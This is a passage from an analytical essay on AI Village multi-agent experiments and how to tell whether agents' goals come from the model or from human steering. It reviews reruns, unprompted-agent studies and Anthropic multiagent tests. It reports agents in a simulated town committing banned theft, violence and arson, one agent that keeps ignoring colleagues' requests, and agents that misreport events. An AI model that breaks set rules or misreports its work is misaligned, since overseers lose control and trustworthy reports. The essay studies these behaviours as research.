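Suppose the researchers repeat the experiment with a suggestion to write a story, and 19 of 20 groups write one after the suggestion and 17 of 20 without it. The suggestion then raises the rate by only 10 percentage points. In both experiments, a typical transcript from a group that received the suggestion would show a person proposing something and the agents taking it up, so someone reading a single transcript could not tell whether the suggestion had mattered.

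We have only one run for the real story event, and in it the agents chose an event after people had suggested one. With one success in one attempt, the standard two-sided 95% interval for P(event | suggestion) runs from 2.5% to 100%. The interval excludes probabilities below 2.5% because they would produce a success in fewer than 2.5% of single runs, which is the cutoff on each side of a 95% interval. One success gives no reason to rule out any higher probability.

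We have no runs at all without the suggestion, and even 20 of them would leave some doubt. If none of the 20 groups chose an event, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the baseline rate p would be:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If the runs are independent, the agents might therefore still choose an event unprompted in about one run in seven. Four agents reading one another's messages count as one run, because all four may follow one agent's idea.

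The result also depends on how broadly the researchers describe the goal. The agents' weekend plan to reach a million people would count as a recurrence of "gather an audience" but not of "gather 100 people in one place". Researchers need to choose the description before they look at the runs, because otherwise they could make almost any goal seem to recur by describing it loosely enough.

It seems best to report results from runs with blank memories separately from results from runs with one agent's memory. A goal that recurs with blank memories comes from the model, or from something else that all the runs share. If a goal recurs only with one agent's memory, it comes from that agent's history. Such a goal could still be the agent's own, since a person's goals also depend on their past, and an agent with a blank memory is arguably a different agent. But much of what a Village agent remembers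 came from organisers and viewers, so its history is partly a record of earlier steering, and we have to ask who shaped it.

### What else changed when the chat closed

The organisers changed one influence on the agents when they closed the public chat. Comparing runs from before and after the closure doesn't isolate the effect of suggestions, because several confounds (other changes that could explain the same difference) came at about the same time, as the timeline on AI Digest's site shows.

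| Date in 2025 | Changes in the Village |
|---|---|
| About 3 July | The chat closes partway through the merchandise contest |
| 16 July | The chat reopens for a holiday |
| 18 July | The chat closes again, the agents go from two to three hours a day, and a new goal begins |
| 18 August | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 join, and a new goal begins |
| 8 September | Claude Opus 4 leaves, and a new goal begins |
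| 30 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 joins |
| 22 October | The agents go from three to four hours a day, and Claude Haiku 4.5 joins |

From July until 18 August, only the four agents from June were running, although Tekofsky summarises July to September as seven agents running three hours a day. These weeks are more useful for a comparison than that summary suggests, because the chat closed while the models stayed the same. Unfortunately, the agents spent most of this time designing a benchmark, which they had never done with viewers present.

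The two summer holidays come closer to a fair comparison, because the same four agents were free to choose what to do in both. On 16 and 17 July, with viewers in the chat, they played a game that a viewer had proposed and fixed a fault in their shops that viewers had found. From 13 to 15 August, they built "Global Data Mosaic", a project to collect environmental data and photographs from the public. We would expect this difference if viewers had been steering the agents in July. However, each holiday lasted only two or three days, the agents were already thinking about their shops in July because the contest had just ended, and we are not certain that viewers were absent in August.

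Running an open and a closed chat at the same time would be a better test. AI Digest may have done this since. Its profile of DeepSeek-V3.2 lists a project for coordinating "between Main Village and Open-Chat Village agents", and the name "Open-Chat Village" suggests a second village where the public can write. If the agents in both villages run on the same models and have the same goals, the difference between the villages would be much stronger evidence than the change in the summer of 2025. However, the public dataset has a record for only one village.

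These confounds matter for the view that closing the chat made the agents' strategies their own, which Binksmith hedges because of email and the web. The closure removed the most direct route for suggestions, but other influences remained. The organisers still wrote the goals and standing instructions, so even a strategy that no one suggested was a response to a goal they had set. Agents also kept memories from the months with viewers, which is how Gemini 2.5 Pro came to sell a bear T-shirt a week after the viewers who inspired it had lost access to the chat. Newcomers had no such memories, but they worked alongside agents that did. A newer model's training data may also include accounts of the Village's earlier goals.

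Training is a different kind of influence because it shaped the model before anyone in the Village spoke to it. If we ruled out every goal that came from training, no agent could have a goal of its own. Comparing runs shows only whether the goal came from the model or from the setup people gave it, which includes the other agents. Closing the chat to viewers may have made those agents more influential, since they then wrote nearly all the messages.

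### Reruns and second copies

AI Digest has tried changing the agents' companions. It reran the August 2025 games contest without letting the agents share information in a chat.

Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* reports that in the original contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried chess, solitaire, Sudoku and Minesweeper before following Claude Opus 4 to 2048. Sonnet's best score was 3,076, slightly above Opus 4's 3,036. Grok 4 briefly copied GPT-5's choice of Minesweeper. AI Digest (2025) describes the agents as converging on 2048. According to Tekofsky, the agents in the rerun stuck with whatever game they landed on first. She thinks the copiers scored higher than they would have alone.

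The rerun is direct evidence that other agents can change what an agent decides to do. We cannot tell how large the effect is, because AI Digest has not published the number of reruns, the models in them or the games they chose. The effect also cannot be the same for every agent. GPT-5 picked Minesweeper within a minute and, even with the chat available, spent the whole week playing it or making a spreadsheet. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games, mostly because it kept deciding that they were broken, a reason that does not depend on other agents.

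AI Digest has also given some of the Village's goals to a single agent. Tekofsky reports that one agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. This doesn't show whether the lone agent chose the same projects, because an agent could raise as much money as a team by different means.

AI Digest concluded that its own scaffold (the software around the model) was not limiting Claude Opus 4.5 much, because two instances of the model in different scaffolds were similarly competent. AI Digest did not test why the two instances chose such different projects in February 2026. It would need to run several copies in each scaffold, all starting from the same memory, to learn whether the scaffold or the memory caused the difference.

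### Agents that persuade each other

AI Digest's article *Persuasion in the AI Village* is about DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its subtitle is "Numbermaxxing, patternmaxxing and evangelizing", and "numbermaxxing" presumably refers to DeepSeek-V3.2's habit of scoring itself. The public record shows colleagues trying at length to change each agent's mind, with different results.

From July to November 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2's goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village, and it measured its progress in points. It once reported "Relationship quality at 84.25 points (210.625% enhanced)". According to its profile, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote, three other agents repeatedly warned it against scoring relationships. It apologised, described the scores differently and kept counting points. Later that autumn, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 asked it to stop posting status updates,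 and it posted eight more after the second request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its mind much faster. By June 2026 it had believed for weeks that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. On 22 June Tekofsky gave every other agent the goal of helping it. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), in a summary written by a model, describes the whole Village persuading Gemini to drop this belief. Gemini ran some basic network tests and withdrew its theory when the results contradicted it. By the end of the afternoon it had published a blog.

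In both cases, checking a fact seems to have worked better than giving advice. DeepSeek-V3.2 ignored the arguments against scoring, but it lowered its score for itself from 98 to about 30 after Claude Opus 4.8 looked for DeepSeek's comments on GitHub and found that none had been posted. Gemini gave up its theory after running tests itself. That fits the trouble people had in 2025 with o3's contact list, which they could deny but not disprove.

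Two cases are too few to establish this, though, and they differ in other ways. Tekofsky's announcement may have swayed Gemini before any colleague spoke, because it came from an organiser and treated Gemini as an agent in need of help. The organisers had also decided that the other agents should persuade it. To separate these influences, researchers would need copies of Gemini with the same false belief. Some would receive arguments from colleagues, some only a request to run the tests, and some nothing.

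### Agents with no task

Outside the Village, a few researchers have run experiments closer to the ideal one. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task and watched what they did. He ran six models three times each. Five of them were also in the Village in 2025: o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The sixth was Claude Sonnet 4.

Each agent started with an empty memory and worked alone. It could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." When the agent finished a response, the software restarted it with its full history, and each run lasted ten cycles.

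Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs the agents gave themselves a project and carried it out. In four they experimented on themselves, such as by predicting their own next action. In the other seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
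| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prompt was the same every time, so the differences between models are good evidence that the model influences what an agent does with its freedom. The evidence is less conclusive about any single model. All three of Claude Opus 4.1's runs were philosophical, which gives a 95% interval of 29% to 100% for the share of its runs that would be, by the same method as before. Szeider also set the models to vary their wording very little from run to run, which would tend to make a model's three runs alike, although Grok 4 still produced all three patterns.

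The recurring pattern is a broad type of activity. In one run, o3 read about ant colonies, invented an algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark paths to avoid, and wrote code to test it, though it had no way to run the code. We can say that o3 tends to set itself projects, but nothing suggests that it would choose ants again.

People steered these agents too, even without giving them a task. The agents read in their prompt that they existed in cycles and were there for "continuous exploration". They had no files or colleagues to look at, so their own situation was one of the few subjects available. The operator's replies also influenced them. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 asked how the game it was playing with the operator could be won, and the operator replied that it was "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal". The agent's final reflections were about how limits create meaning.

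The models that philosophised about themselves also sent the operator more messages. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8.3 messages per run and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 7.7, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5 and 0.7 for o3. The conversations may have encouraged the philosophy, or agents inclined to philosophise may look for someone to talk to. Szeider could test these explanations by repeating the runs with an operator who never answers.

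Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs for Szeider, but in its free weeks in the Village it played Sudoku, compared online courses and made a timeline of AI. So its interest in its own nature depends a good deal on the setting.

Tekofsky asked whether a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro would start blaming bugs. In Szeider's three runs with Gemini, it did not, and no agent in any of the 18 runs expressed unhappiness with the limits of its tools. This suggests that Gemini needs something from the Village to develop the habit, most likely mouse control, which lets it misclick, or a memory full of past faults. Ten cycles may also have been too few for the habit to appear.

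At the end of the runs, Szeider gave each of the 18 histories to all six models and asked them to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). GPT-5's average ratings stayed between 1.0 and 3.7 whatever history it had. Grok 4 gave itself an average of 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with Claude Sonnet 4's. Each average comes from only three histories, and the ratings don't measure goals. But they show that a history can greatly change what one model reports about itself and barely affect what another reports, so researchers would have to test the influence of memory separately for each model.

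### Agents in different company

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) varied which models the agents lived alongside. They built a simulated town with more than 40 places, such as a town hall and a library, and ran five versions of it for 15 days with ten agents each. In four versions, all the agents ran on the same model, a different one in each, and the fifth version mixed all four models. The agents had the same roles, rules and starting resources in every version. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed all three.

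The table shows the share of each model's actions that were thefts, punches or arson.

| Model | With only its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's offence rate fell by about nine tenths in a mixed population, while the others' rates changed little. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the population around it. Grok's numbers fit this well, but all ten agents in the Grok town were dead within four days, so its rate there comes from a short period in a collapsing society. Claude's rise to 0.04% amounts to three offences in 8,168 actions and could easily be chance.

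Even agents with the same model and the same neighbours behaved differently. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of its 237 offences, and the third committed three. Their assigned roles and what happened to each of them in the first few days may explain some of this difference. One instance is therefore weak evidence of how a model generally behaves, and the Village has only one instance of nearly every model.

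The figures come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and got the same general outcome, though the exact numbers varied. They studied whether agents kept to rules, and agents might be easier or harder to influence when choosing projects.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes evidence more relevant to how agents choose projects. When Anthropic asked a group of its models to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can translate its own code. In a fiction-writing experiment with no guidance about the subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another case, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their copy of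 the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Nobody had suggested any of these, and they recurred, so by our test they came from the agents. But it would be odd to say that 18 agents wanted that name, when it was probably just the most likely thing for the model to write in that situation. Recurrence can show where a choice came from without showing that the agent cares about it. For evidence of that, we would want to see the agent put up with some difficulty, for instance by returning to the project after an interruption or turning down an easier one.

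Anthropic's results also cast doubt on whether the agents would have chosen such varied projects unprompted in the Village's free week in October 2025. Six agents picked six different projects after Binksmith suggested that they not all choose the same one. The agents also ran on different models and had different memories, which made them less likely to choose the same project. A rerun without his suggestion would show how much of the variety it caused.

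Two further experiments by Anthropic measured how much agents rely on what other agents tell them. In one, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent, but it could work out who was lying by comparing reports that overlapped. At higher lying rates, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models.

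In the other experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had a private fact that favoured the better one. Across 400 discussions per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

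Agents can therefore trust a liar too much and, in a group, ignore a member who knows better. Both tendencies would make it hard to trace a goal in the Village, because a group may adopt a plan its members had all heard of already, perhaps from a kickoff message, and never consider an agent's own idea. Both experiments used only Claude models, though, and concerned facts with right answers. Agents may give way more or less easily when they are choosing what to do.

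### Coding the transcripts

Researchers who cannot run new experiments can learn a lot from the Village's released data. AI Digest's dataset has about 123,000 chat messages from agents and humans, 165,000 memory entries and 37,000 computer sessions, each with the agent's stated aim. AI Digest also offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for exploring the data and writing up the findings.

A study of who proposed each project could go as follows:

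1. Define a project, for example as work that takes up at least three computer sessions, and list every project from the sessions' stated aims.
2. Search backwards from the first session for the earliest mention of the idea in the chat, the goals, the agents' memories and the screenshots, which may show an email or a web page.
3. Record who made that mention: an organiser, a viewer, an invited helper, an outsider, another agent or the agent itself. Allow "unclear" as an answer.
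4. Separately, list every suggestion that a person made, including those the agents ignored.
5. Have two people code the same sample without seeing each other's answers, and report how often they agree.

The list of suggestions in step 4 matters most because it is needed to calculate what share the agents took up. Nobody has published a count of all the suggestions, and accounts of the Village mention the ones the agents acted on, such as the cat videos and the mascot, but only a few of the refusals. Taking up 15 suggestions out of 20 would mean the agents were very easy to steer, while 15 out of 2,000 would mean they mostly kept to their work.

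The coders would also need the dataset's log of changes to the prompts and tools, because an agent might start a project after getting a new tool, even if nobody mentions the tool. They should check agents' statements against the screenshots, since AI Digest warns that agents misreport what happened.

Even perfect coding would show only who mentioned an idea first. A viewer may propose something an agent was about to do anyway, as in the hypothetical story experiment. Viewers also chose their suggestions while watching the agents, so they may have proposed stories to agents that already seemed to enjoy writing. The agents would then take up many suggestions that had little effect on what they did.

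Coders can also wrongly credit an agent with an idea. Even if they find no earlier mention of it, the idea may have come from a web page the agent read or from its standing instructions. The public dataset leaves out the exact prompts, although AI Digest may release them to vetted researchers. Reading the records also can't show what the agents would have done if no human had spoken to them, because that would require separate runs.

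Those runs need not be very expensive. Binksmith put the Village's costs in June 2026 at around $10,000 a month, when about 15 agents ran for 20 hours a week. That is roughly 1,300 agent-hours a month, or $7.70 each. An experiment like the hypothetical one, with 40 groups of four agents and two hours for each group to agree on a goal, would cost:

40 × 4 × 2 × $7.70 ≈ $2,500

The test would have to use newer agents. Anthropic has withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which helped choose the story event in May 2025, so the original team can no longer repeat that choice.
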